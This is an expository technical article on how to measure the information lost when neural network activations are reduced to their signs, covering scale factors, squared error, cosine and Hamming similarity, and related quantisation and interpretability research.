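# Metrics for the information lost when neural activations are reduced to signs

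## Activations, signs and the sign-only copy

When an artificial neural network processes an image or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, each with a sign and a size. Keeping only the signs reduces each number to a single bit. The amount of information lost matters for compression, where the reduction saves memory, and for interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal numbers represent. Researchers measure the loss in several ways, including squared error, cosine similarity, Hamming similarity, the accuracy of simple classifiers, and the change in the network's output. The same reduction can score badly on one of these measures and well on another.

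### Layers, logits and the residual stream

A layer is one step of a neural network's computation. In the simplest design, the feedforward network, a layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, and then applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each entry separately. The best-known activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer for one input to the network, and each number is a coordinate. A vector with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls the "activation space".

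The final layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer has a feature that the feedforward network lacks. At each position in the text it maintains a running vector. Every layer computes an update from this vector, and from the vectors at earlier positions, and the update is an addition to the vector, never a replacement for it. If the vector starts as h₀ and the layers contribute updates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, then after L layers it equals

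h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L.

This running vector is called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name comes from adding to the vector, and credits it to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the final step, in which the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the output head, to obtain the logits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between the model's components across layers and positions. An error introduced there can therefore reach everything downstream.

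### Superposition

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". In the simplest account, each feature i has its own direction wᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector is a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and is zero when the feature is absent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used the term superposition for the case where n is larger than d, so that the network represents more features than it has coordinates. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular, and so some of the feature directions must overlap. Take three features in two coordinates, with directions 120 degrees apart. Switching on the first at strength 1 produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two, although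 both are absent. Such false readings are called interference, and a network can tolerate them if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

Small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on sparse features often placed two features on one axis, pointing opposite ways. If only one of the pair is active, the sign of the coordinate shows which one, and its size shows how strongly. If both are active, say at strengths 3 and 2, the coordinate is their difference, 1, and its sign shows only which is stronger. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a decoder ending in a ReLU recovers two such features from the full coordinate almost perfectly as they become sparser, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. In wide layers, many features are spread over many coordinates,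 and it is much less obvious what a single sign can identify.

### Splitting a coordinate into sign and magnitude

Any real number is its sign times its absolute value. For an activation vector x with coordinates x₁, …, x_d, write

xⱼ = sⱼ · mⱼ, with sⱼ equal to +1 or −1 and mⱼ = |xⱼ|.

The vector of all the sⱼ is the sign pattern, and the mⱼ are the magnitudes. For example, x = (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) has sign pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) and magnitudes (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate gives back x exactly, so the split loses no information.

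Reducing a vector to its signs loses the magnitudes of its coordinates. Four coordinates allow only 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns, and infinitely many vectors share each one. For example, (0.1, −40, 2, −7) has the same pattern as x. Geometrically, the pattern determines which of the 2^d corner regions of the space contains the vector, but not its position within that region.

Two papers from 2026 supply most of the evidence on how much this matters in trained networks. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether image classifiers depend more on signs or on magnitudes. They trained feedforward networks, residual networks and vision transformers on small standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10. They then classified images from sign patterns alone, which they call the "sign code", and separately corrupted either the signs or the magnitudes inside the running network.

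Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, worked mainly on four language models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, whose residual streams have between 2,560 and 5,120 coordinates. They looked for concepts as sets of coordinates that agree in sign. They also fed only the signs into the output head to see which next tokens the model would favour. Storing each sign as one bit takes a thirty-second of the space of a 32-bit number, so the sign patterns for the whole vocabulary of their largest model, at one layer, fit into 93 megabytes.

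The two groups mostly took their signs from different places. Göring and colleagues used the outputs of activation functions in feedforward networks. They considered only functions that preserve sign, such as tanh, ReLU and its smooth relatives SiLU and GELU. With these functions, the sign of a coordinate shows which side of a learned boundary the input fell on. Nalagatla and colleagues studied the residual stream, where no activation function acts on individual coordinates. For that reason, Elhage and colleagues gave it as an example of a space whose axes have no special status. A result about signs in one of these places does not necessarily apply to the other.

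### From a sign pattern to a sign-only copy

A sign pattern has no scale, so an analyst has to turn it into a vector with a definite scale, called a sign-only copy, before measuring its distance from the original vector or substituting it for the original in the network. Building the copy requires a zero point, a rule for exact zeros and a scale factor, and each of these can differ between papers that use the phrase "keeping only the signs".

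The zero point is the value that separates positive from negative. It can be ordinary zero, but if a coordinate is far to one side of zero on every input, its sign carries almost no information about which input is present. The alternative is to take the sign of xⱼ − zⱼ, where zⱼ is a typical value of the coordinate, and add zⱼ back when building the copy. Suppose the first coordinate of the example averages 4 over many inputs and the others average 0. The centred vector is then (−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5), and the first sign flips from positive to negative. Nalagatla and colleagues used ordinary zero in some tests and each coordinate's mean in others, taken either over the vocabulary, with tokens fed in one at a time, or over running text. These choices can give the same vector different sign patterns.

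Exact zeros need a rule because zero is neither positive nor negative. The sign function in standard numerical software returns 0 for it, and this third value doesn't fit the one-bit format. Göring and colleagues count zero as −1. The choice hardly matters for smooth activation functions, which almost never output an exact zero, but ReLU outputs zeros constantly. Passing the example through ReLU gives (3, 0, 0.5, 0), and under their rule its sign pattern is still (+1, −1, +1, −1). Multiplying this pattern by the mean magnitude, 0.875, turns the two zeros into −0.875, which ReLU can never output.

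That leaves the scale factor, the number or numbers that multiply the sign pattern. Let a be the running example (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5), and let b = (1, −3, 2.5, −1.5) be a second input with the same sign pattern. Treat the pair as a complete dataset, keep the zero point at 0, and use mean magnitudes as scale factors. (The next section shows in what sense the mean is the best choice.)

| Scale factor | Sign-only copy of a | Sign-only copy of b | Real numbers kept besides the signs |
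|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | None |
| One per vector | (1.25, −1.25, 1.25, −1.25) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | One for every input |
| One per dataset | (1.625, −1.625, 1.625, −1.625) | (1.625, −1.625, 1.625, −1.625) | One in total |
| One per coordinate and sign | (2, −2, 1.5, −1) | (2, −2, 1.5, −1) | Up to two per coordinate, in total |

Only the per-vector scale factor gives a and b different copies, because it restores one real number for each input, the average size of the vector's coordinates. Strictly speaking, such a copy is no longer built from signs alone. One number adds little to several thousand sign bits, but without it a vector and its double have identical copies. The scale factor doesn't restore the relative sizes of the coordinates, so (0.5, −0.5, 3, −1) still has the same copy as a.

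The other rules use constants that the analyst fixes in advance, so only the signs in the copy depend on the input. The most flexible of these rules uses a separate scale factor for each coordinate and sign. If a coordinate takes the values 3, 1, −0.2 and −0.4 on four inputs, its mean magnitude is 2 when positive and 0.3 when negative, so the copy holds 2 or −0.3 depending on the sign. Göring and colleagues use this rule in their theory and prove that, of all estimates of a magnitude from its sign, the mean magnitude given that sign has the smallest mean squared error. For ReLU, the mean magnitude for the negative sign is exactly 0, so silent coordinates stay at 0, unlike with a single scale factor. For SiLU and GELU, it is usually small but above zero. In trained tanh networks the two means are nearly equal, so one scale factor per coordinate would do almost as well.

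Nalagatla and colleagues set every magnitude to 1 in their main test on language models. In a toy model of superposition, they replaced the magnitudes in each vector with their mean, to separate the loss of magnitude information from a change of scale. Their toy-model result therefore comes from vectors that keep slightly more information than those in the language-model test.

### What each measure asks

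Relative squared error and cosine similarity measure how close the sign-only copy is to the original activation vector. Relative squared error is the squared distance between the two vectors divided by the squared length of the original. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Neither metric accounts for what the network does with the vector.

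Hamming similarity compares two inputs by the share of coordinates on which their sign patterns agree, so (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, −1) have a similarity of 0.75. It can show whether related inputs, such as two pictures of dogs, are still close together after the magnitudes of their activations are removed. It needs no scale factor because it uses only the signs.

Linear-probe accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can detect a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is toxic. The classifier, called a linear probe, is trained to detect the property by comparing a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. If a probe works on sign patterns, the signs keep information about the property in an easily accessible form.

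In patching, researchers replace the activation vector during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) to see how the output changes. KL divergence measures how far the patched output probabilities are from the original ones. Top-k agreement is a cruder measure of how often the original model's highest-scoring output is still among the patched model's k highest-scoring outputs.

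A probe can recover the right answer from an intact activation vector even when the network's output is wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, with evidence in the prompt that contradicted common sense, such as a stipulation that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the models' internal vectors recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models answered only 35% to 52.5% of the same questions correctly. A high probe score on sign patterns would therefore not show whether the network could still perform its task with a sign-only copy in place of the original.

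## Mean-squared error after rescaling and cosine similarity

Unlike cosine similarity, relative squared error depends on the scale factor of the sign-only copy. When each vector's scale factor is chosen to minimize its error, either metric can be calculated from the other. This no longer holds when an analyst averages the metrics over many vectors or uses one scale factor for a whole dataset.

### The best scale factor for one vector

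Let x be an activation vector with d coordinates, with signs sⱼ and magnitudes mⱼ. A copy with scale factor α has coordinates αsⱼ. Its squared distance from x is

Σ(xⱼ − αsⱼ)² = Σ(mⱼ − α)²,

because xⱼ = sⱼmⱼ, and multiplying a difference by +1 or −1 leaves its square unchanged. The signs have dropped out of the problem. What remains is to find the one number that lies closest to all d magnitudes, and that number is their mean, m̄, since

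Σ(mⱼ − α)² = Σ(mⱼ − m̄)² + d(α − m̄)²

and only the last term depends on α. It vanishes at α = m̄. The best scale factor for a single vector is therefore its mean absolute value.

Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) had already derived this scale factor in *XNOR-Net* for image classifiers with one-bit weights. They also showed that no other pattern B of +1s and −1s gives a lower error than the signs themselves, because the error falls as the sum of the products xⱼBⱼ rises, and that sum is largest when every Bⱼ matches the sign of xⱼ. They then extended the method from weights to the inputs of each layer, assuming that the magnitudes of inputs and weights are independent. Their networks trained with binary values from the start and could adapt to them, so their accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary network loses when someone reduces its activations to signs after training.

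The link with cosine similarity needs one more quantity, the root-mean-square magnitude q = √(Σmⱼ²/d). The length of x is √d·q and the length of the sign pattern is √d. The inner product of the two (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is Σmⱼ = d·m̄. If θ is the angle between them, then

cos θ = d·m̄ / (√d·q · √d) = m̄ / q.

The relative squared error at the best scale factor is

Σ(mⱼ − m̄)² / Σmⱼ² = (q² − m̄²) / q² = 1 − cos²θ.

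So a cosine of 0.9 always corresponds to an error of 0.19, and a cosine of 0.5 to an error of 0.75. The middle expression is the variance of the magnitudes divided by their mean square, so the error measures how uneven the magnitudes are and is zero when they are all equal.

For the running example a = (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5), the magnitudes sum to 5, so the scale factor is 5 / 4 = 1.25. The squared length is 10.5, and the cosine is 5 / (2 × 3.24) = 0.77. The rescaled copy (1.25, −1.25, 1.25, −1.25) differs from a by 1.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75 in the four coordinates. The squares of these errors sum to 4.25, so the relative squared error is 4.25 / 10.5 = 0.40, which matches the identity's 1 − cos². The copy accounts for the other 0.60 of the squared length, and this share is the explained variance if every coordinate averages zero.

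Neither metric depends on which coordinates are large, so (0.5, −0.5, 3, −1), which has the same copy as a, also gets the same two scores. The worst case is a vector with a single non-zero coordinate, whose cosine with its copy is 1/√d. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine is 0.016 and the copy loses 99.98% of the squared length.

### Reference values

In a long vector, m̄ and q are close to the values implied by the coordinates' distribution. For Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean magnitude is σ√(2/π) and the root-mean-square is σ, so the cosine is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and the error is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its magnitudes follow an exponential distribution with mean β and mean square 2β², so the cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the error is 1/2.

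| Distribution of the coordinates | Cosine similarity | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, +m and −m | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform between −u and u | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 0.50 |

These figures are a baseline for observed scores. Normally distributed noise would produce a cosine of 0.80, so an analyst who measures 0.80 on an activation vector can't tell from that score whether the network has arranged its information in the signs. A cosine well below 0.80 suggests that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

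Vectors with few coordinates have slightly lower error than the table implies. Vargaftik, Ben Basat and colleagues (2021) proved in *DRIVE* that the expected error for a d-coordinate vector pointing in a uniformly random direction is exactly (1 − 2/π)(1 − 1/d). For four coordinates this is 0.27, so the running example, at 0.40, is more uneven than a typical Gaussian vector of its size. At 4,096 coordinates the correction is negligible.

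*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) shows that the angle between a random Gaussian vector and its sign pattern approaches arccos √(2/π), or about 37 degrees, as the number of coordinates grows. The paper calls this angle very small, which is reasonable in comparison with the angle between unrelated vectors. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and the cosine between them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a cosine of 0.80 is about 50 standard deviations above chance, yet it corresponds to a relative mean-squared error of 0.36 after rescaling. Even a small cosine can be well above chance in thousands of dimensions, so a high cosine can make a reduction appear to lose less information than it does.

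Anderson and Berg checked the prediction on a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 with binary weights. The training method keeps a continuous weight for every binary one, so they could measure the angle between the continuous and binary weight vectors. The angles were close to the predicted value, but slightly and consistently larger in the higher layers. The continuous weights were roughly Gaussian in every layer but the first. Activations may not be, and outlier coordinates in particular can push the cosine far below 0.80.

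Some of the 0.36 error comes from having only one bit per coordinate, and the rest comes from using that bit to keep the sign. Rate-distortion theory, which deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest average error that any code can reach. For independent Gaussian coordinates and R bits per coordinate, that limit is 2^(−2R) of the variance, which is 0.25 at one bit, so keeping signs adds about 0.11. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding limit for vectors of length 1 in *TurboQuant*, which presents a method for compressing vectors to a few bits per coordinate. They put the error of their one-bit code, which amounts to keeping signs after a random rotation, at about 1.45 times that limit.

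Most of the loss is thus unavoidable at one bit per coordinate, and the other 0.11 comes from coding each coordinate separately. That part is hard to reduce. In *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, Ann, Lee and Oh (2026) coded coordinates in small groups, and at one bit per coordinate the error stayed at 0.363 for pairs and fell only to 0.357 for triples. A second bit per coordinate lowers the error much more, to 0.117. The four levels of the standard two-bit code lie at about ±0.45 and ±1.51 standard deviations, so the extra bit records whether a magnitude is small or large.

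### Several vectors and a common scale factor

The identity between error and cosine holds for each vector separately, but not for averages over vectors. Suppose one layer produces two vectors with cosines of 0.80 each, and another produces two with cosines of 0.58 and 1.00. The first layer has the higher mean cosine, 0.80 against 0.79, but also the higher mean error, 0.36 against 0.33. This happens because the error falls with the square of the cosine, and for a given mean cosine, the mean square is larger when the cosines are more spread out. Ranking layers by mean cosine can therefore give a different order from ranking them by mean error, even when both are computed from the same copies.

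There are also two ways to average the error. The mean of the relative errors counts every vector equally. The pooled error adds up all the squared distances and divides by the sum of all the squared lengths, so long vectors dominate it. The dataset of a and b = (1, −3, 2.5, −1.5) from the earlier table of scale factors shows the effect:

| Scale factor | Error of a | Error of b | Pooled error | Cosine of a | Cosine of b |
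|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| One per vector | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| One per dataset | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| One per coordinate and sign | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With one scale factor for each vector, the mean of the two relative errors is 0.27 and the pooled error is 0.23. The pooled error is lower because b is the longer vector and has the smaller relative error.

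The cosines in the top three rows are identical, since multiplying a vector by a positive number does not turn it. The errors differ because a common scale factor is too large for a and too small for b. In general, a copy with scale factor α has the relative squared error

1 − cos²θ + ((α − m̄)/q)²,

and the last term is the penalty for a scale that does not fit. It can swamp the rest. Give a dataset of Gaussian vectors the scale factor that suits its typical member, and consider a vector a quarter of the typical length. Its copy has a cosine of 0.80, like every other, but a relative squared error of 6.1. Replacing the vector with zeros would have given an error of 1. For a vector four times the typical length the error is 0.72. A large error under a common scale factor may therefore show only that vectors vary in length.

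The identity holds again for the whole dataset treated as one long vector. Joining a and b end to end gives eight coordinates with a mean magnitude of 13/8 = 1.625, which is the best common scale factor. The cosine between the joined vector and its signs is 0.85, and subtracting the square of the unrounded cosine from 1 gives the pooled error, 0.27.

### The sign-conditional mean

The last row of the table follows the rule of Göring and colleagues, whose scale factor is the sign-conditional mean μⱼ(s), the mean magnitude of coordinate j when its sign is s. Their proof that this minimises squared error repeats the argument for m̄, with the average running over inputs instead of over coordinates. Fix a coordinate and a sign, and let ν be any constant that stands in for the magnitude. The mean squared error over the inputs with that sign is

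(variance of the magnitude given the sign) + (μⱼ(s) − ν)².

The variance does not depend on ν, and the other term is zero only at ν = μⱼ(s). This holds for each sign separately, so it holds for both together.

The benefit is greatest when positive and negative values differ in typical size, as they do after ReLU. Let a coordinate be a rectified Gaussian, meaning a standard Gaussian value with its negative half set to zero. Its mean square is 1/2 and its mean magnitude is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Plain ±1 signs with the best single scale factor give

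1 − (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68,

so the copy loses 68% of the mean square. Much of that loss is self-inflicted, because the copy puts −0.40 wherever the coordinate is silent. The sign-conditional means are 0 for the negative sign and √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for the positive one. Now the silent half costs nothing. The active half has variance 1 − 2/π and occurs half the time, so the loss is ½(1 − 2/π) / ½ ≈ 0.36, the ordinary Gaussian figure. The cosine rises from 0.56 to 0.80.

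The signs are the same in both cases, and the 68% and 36% figures differ only because of what the analyst knew about the coordinate beforehand. A figure for "the information lost by keeping signs" therefore means little without the rule for rebuilding the vector. The cosine depends only on the vector if each vector has one scale factor, but it also depends on the dataset if different coordinates have different constants. This is why the cosine of b fell slightly in the table while that of a rose.

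The sign-conditional mean is the best estimate of a coordinate from its own sign, but the signs of the other coordinates can add information. Suppose two coordinates take only the values (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), equally often. Each coordinate has a mean magnitude of 2 under either sign, so every entry of the copy is off by 1 and the pooled error is 0.20. Yet the two signs together identify the vector completely, because the magnitudes are 3 when the signs match and 1 when they differ. Squared error after rescaling is therefore an upper limit on the error of the best decoder that uses the whole sign pattern, and the gap can be large when coordinates depend on each other.

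### Least error against faithful inner products

Networks mostly use an activation vector by taking its inner product with other vectors, such as the rows of a weight matrix, and linear probes do the same. The scale factor that minimizes squared error is a poor choice for preserving the size of those inner products.

To see why, split the copy into a part along x and a remainder r perpendicular to x:

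αs = (α·m̄/q²)·x + r.

At α = m̄, the multiplier of x is m̄²/q² = cos²θ. The inner product of the copy with a vector y is then cos²θ times the true one, plus the inner product of y with r. If y is as likely to point with r as against it, the second term averages out, leaving cos²θ times the true inner product. This factor is 0.60 for the running example and 2/π ≈ 0.64 for Gaussian coordinates. Zandieh and colleagues derived the 2/π for randomly rotated vectors. The rotation gives any vector nearly Gaussian coordinates and makes the direction of r random.

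The least-error copy is the point nearest to x on the line through the sign pattern. Its length is cos θ times that of x. Projecting it back onto x multiplies its length by cos θ again.

A larger scale factor, α = q²/m̄, undoes the shrinkage by making the multiplier of x exactly 1. The inner products are then unbiased, meaning correct on average over the random rotation, but the copy lies further from x. The intermediate choice α = q gives the copy the same length as the original.

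| Aim | Scale factor | Relative squared error | Average factor on inner products | Error for Gaussian coordinates | Scale and error for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least error | m̄ | 1 − cos²θ | cos²θ | 0.36 | 1.25, 0.40 |
| Equal length | q | 2 − 2cos θ | cos θ | 0.40 | 1.62, 0.46 |
| Unbiased inner products | q²/m̄ | 1/cos²θ − 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 2.10, 0.68 |

All three copies have the same signs and the same cosine, so an error of 0.57 in one paper and 0.36 in another may come from the same reduction.

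Vargaftik and colleagues worked out the cases at both ends of this table for distributed training, in which many machines each send a long vector of proposed weight changes to a server that averages them. Sending one bit per coordinate keeps the messages small. If every machine holds the same vector and uses the least-error scale, the shrinkage remains after averaging. With the unbiased scale and independent rotations, the error of the average is inversely proportional to the number of machines. For Gaussian coordinates, the least-error scale gives one machine an error of 0.36, of which 0.23 is a random remainder that averaging reduces and 0.13 is shrinkage that it cannot. The unbiased scale gives one machine a larger error, 0.57, but with three machines its error is smaller, at 0.19 against 0.21.

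When a feature is read as the inner product with a direction y, the better scale depends on the cosine between y and x. For a randomly chosen y, the least-error copy also gives the smaller squared error in the inner product. Most directions are almost perpendicular to x, so the inner product is near zero and shrinking it adds little error. The unbiased copy becomes better once the cosine exceeds about 1.6/√d, which is 0.025 for 4,096 coordinates. A feature that is strongly present on the input would normally be well above that threshold, so the scale that minimises the distance to the whole vector understates the features that matter most on that input.

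Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of inner products between a single copy and other vectors, because they all shrink by the same factor. This is why Nalagatla and colleagues could leave every magnitude at 1 when they ranked next tokens. Probabilities do change. For example, multiplying logits of 2 and 0 by 0.64 lowers the larger probability from 0.88 to 0.78. The ranking can also change when one y is compared with many different copies, since each copy has its own cosine and so its own factor.

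All of this assumes that y is unrelated to r, but in a trained network the two may be related. In the running example, the inner product with (1, 0, 0, 0) is 3, and the least-error copy gives 1.25. With (0, 0, 1, 0), the copy gives 1.25 instead of 0.5. Neither change matches the average factor of 0.60. Training can also produce a relation that helps preserve inner products. Anderson and Berg compared the inner products of real activations with the continuous and binary versions of each weight vector, and found them highly correlated. They then shuffled the activations to make the coordinates independent, in which case the correlation should equal the cosine between the two weight vectors. In the higher layers the correlation dropped substantially, which means that binarising the weights had preserved the inner products on real data better than the cosine alone would predict. In the first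 layer, whose inputs are image pixels, shuffling raised the correlation.

Recent interest in the bias comes from efforts to reduce the memory that language models need for long texts. A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Attention, the operation that carries information between positions, scores each token by the inner product of its key with a query vector from the current position. In TurboQuant, Zandieh and colleagues compress the stored keys and values. They use all but one bit per coordinate for a least-error code and the last bit for a correction that removes the bias. The correction, called QJL, stores the signs of the remaining error along independently drawn random directions.

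Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, objected that rescaling alone gives a lower error. At one bit, the unbiased scale from DRIVE has an error of 0.57, compared with 1.57 for QJL. The same six researchers wrote both the note and *DRIVE*, so they have a stake in the comparison. But Ann and colleagues separately derived the same 0.57 for inner products, and Zandieh and colleagues give 1.57 as the constant for their own method at one bit. Ann and colleagues also conclude that no existing method is best on every criterion.

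Unbiased inner products do not guarantee unbiased attention. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) notes that the softmax exponentiates the scores, so Gaussian errors with mean zero and variance σ² multiply the exponentials by e^(σ²/2) on average. This factor cancels if it is equal for all keys, but not if the highest-scoring keys also have the noisiest quantised copies. Squared error on the keys is an even weaker guide, and *HeadQ* (2026) proves that it cannot rank the damage to attention. Adding the same vector to every key raises all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so the squared error can grow without limit while the softmax output stays the same. A much smaller change that differs between keys can alter the attention.

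## Hamming similarity between sign patterns

A vector and its sign-only copy have the same signs, so their Hamming similarity is always 1, however inaccurate the copy is. For the running example a = (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5), even the best rescaled copy loses 40% of the squared length, but the similarity is still 1. Hamming similarity is therefore useful only for studying how different inputs relate to each other.

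If two sign patterns with d coordinates differ on a fraction D of them, their Hamming similarity is 1 − D. Their inner product is d(1 − 2D), because each agreement contributes +1 and each disagreement −1. Both patterns have Euclidean norm √d, so the cosine between them is 1 − 2D. Ranking inputs by Hamming similarity therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the cosine between their patterns. Unrelated inputs whose signs are equally often positive and negative have an expected Hamming similarity of 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.

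The cosine between the original activation vectors can be quite different from the cosine between their sign patterns. For example, the vector b = (1, −3, 2.5, −1.5) has the same sign pattern as a, but the cosine between a and b is 0.57, an angle of 55 degrees. An analyst has to assume something about the coordinates to infer an angle from the number of matching signs.

### From angles to signs

The simplest case uses signs along random directions. If two vectors x and y are at an angle of θ radians and a direction r is drawn uniformly at random, the inner products of r with x and with y have different signs with probability θ/π. Only the part of r in the plane of x and y affects these signs, and its direction within the plane is uniformly random. The line perpendicular to this part divides the plane into a positive and a negative half, so the signs differ exactly when the line passes between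 x and y. The line's orientation is uniform over π radians, and θ of those radians separate the vectors.

Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, used this fact to split the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Their algorithm represents each node as a vector and groups the nodes by which side of a random hyperplane their vectors fall on. On average, the number of links between the groups is at least 0.87856 times the maximum possible. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, studied hash functions that give two objects the same value with probability equal to their similarity. Signs along random directions have this property if similarity is defined as 1 − θ/π. A list of such signs is a compact summary of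 a vector, and comparing two lists gives an estimate of the angle between their vectors.

The same formula holds for a network's fixed coordinate axes if the values along them are Gaussian. Suppose each pair (xⱼ, yⱼ) is jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ. Up to scale, xⱼ and yⱼ are then the inner products of a random two-dimensional Gaussian vector with two fixed vectors at an angle of arccos ρ. The Gaussian vector has a uniformly random direction, so by the previous argument the signs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Over many independent coordinates, the cosine between x and y approaches ρ, and the share of differing signs approaches θ/π. The variance can differ between coordinates, as long as each coordinate has the same variance for both inputs and ρ is the same for all coordinates.

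| Angle between vectors | Cosine between vectors | Share of signs that differ | Hamming similarity | Cosine between patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Vectors separated by a small angle differ in more signs than their cosine might suggest. At 10 degrees the vectors are almost parallel, but about 142 of 2,560 signs differ, because a slight change can flip the sign of a coordinate near zero.

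The formula gives the expected share of signs that disagree, and the observed share varies around it. With d independent signs and a probability p of disagreement, the standard deviation of the share is √(p(1 − p)/d). At 60 degrees, p is 1/3, so with 2,560 signs the standard deviation is √((1/3)(2/3)/2,560) = 0.0093. Multiplying by 180 degrees gives a standard error of about 1.7 degrees in the estimated angle. The error rises to 3.1 degrees with 768 signs and 21 degrees with 16.

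### Where trained coordinates break the rule

These error estimates require independent signs. Nalagatla and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of signs, which is 0 bits for independent signs and 1 bit for two balanced signs that always match. For individual tokens in Qwen 3.5-4B, a language model with 2,560 coordinates, the mean was only 0.0008 bits. For balanced signs, this corresponds to a squared correlation of about 0.0011, which is also the correlation between agreement on one coordinate and agreement on another when the two inputs are unrelated. Because each sign can depend on 2,559 others, even this small correlation multiplies the variance of the Hamming similarity by 1 + 2,559 × 0.0011, or about 3.8. The 2,560 signs are therefore only as precise as roughly 670 independent ones. By the same calculation, the 5,120 signs of Qwen3-32B, with a mean of 0.0036 bits,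 are as precise as roughly 190 independent ones.

Dependence between coordinates makes the estimate of the angle noisier, while other departures from the Gaussian case shift it. Hamming similarity counts every coordinate equally, whereas the angle depends mostly on the large ones. For example, (10, 1, −1, 1) and (10, −1, 1, −1) are 20 degrees apart but differ in three of four signs, which would imply an angle of 135 degrees. Coordinates that are nearly always positive cause the opposite error, because they agree for almost any two inputs and make unrelated inputs look similar.

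ReLU causes a further mismatch because a neuron that is inactive for both inputs counts as an agreement but adds nothing to the inner product of the activation vectors. Göring and colleagues point out that two inputs can each activate half of a layer's neurons and have perpendicular sign patterns even though a quarter of the layer's neurons are active for both. If all active neurons have the same activation value, the activation vectors are 60 degrees apart. The rule then predicts that a third of the signs will differ, but half do.

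An analyst who only wants to estimate angles can avoid these biases by taking signs along random directions instead of the network's own axes. However, this does not test whether the signs of the network's coordinates are informative. Göring and colleagues instead use random projections to shorten very long sign patterns in some tests. Because they project the patterns after removing the magnitudes, the result estimates the angle between the sign patterns, not between the original activation vectors.

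### Nearest neighbours and the sign gap

Most experiments with Hamming similarity have tested whether inputs with similar signs belong to the same class, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of angles. Treating a network's signs as a hash predates the two main papers. Göring and colleagues credit *Neural Networks Behave as Hash Encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) with showing that a trained classifier's sign patterns can serve as a hash, and their own experiments extend the result to smooth activation functions.

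They recorded the sign pattern of the last hidden layer for every training image. To classify a test image, they found the 15 training images with the smallest Hamming distance to it and took a majority vote of their labels. This classifier did not use magnitudes, earlier layers, or the network's output weights. The signs came from the last activation function in feedforward networks and from the residual stream after the final block in vision transformers. For residual networks, they first divided each channel's map of the image into four patches and kept the majority sign of each.

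Göring and colleagues define the sign gap as the absolute difference between the error rates of this vote and the full network. They trained 540 models across three architectures, four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random seeds. The vote was about as accurate as the network across these models, with no consistent difference between architectures, activation functions or datasets.

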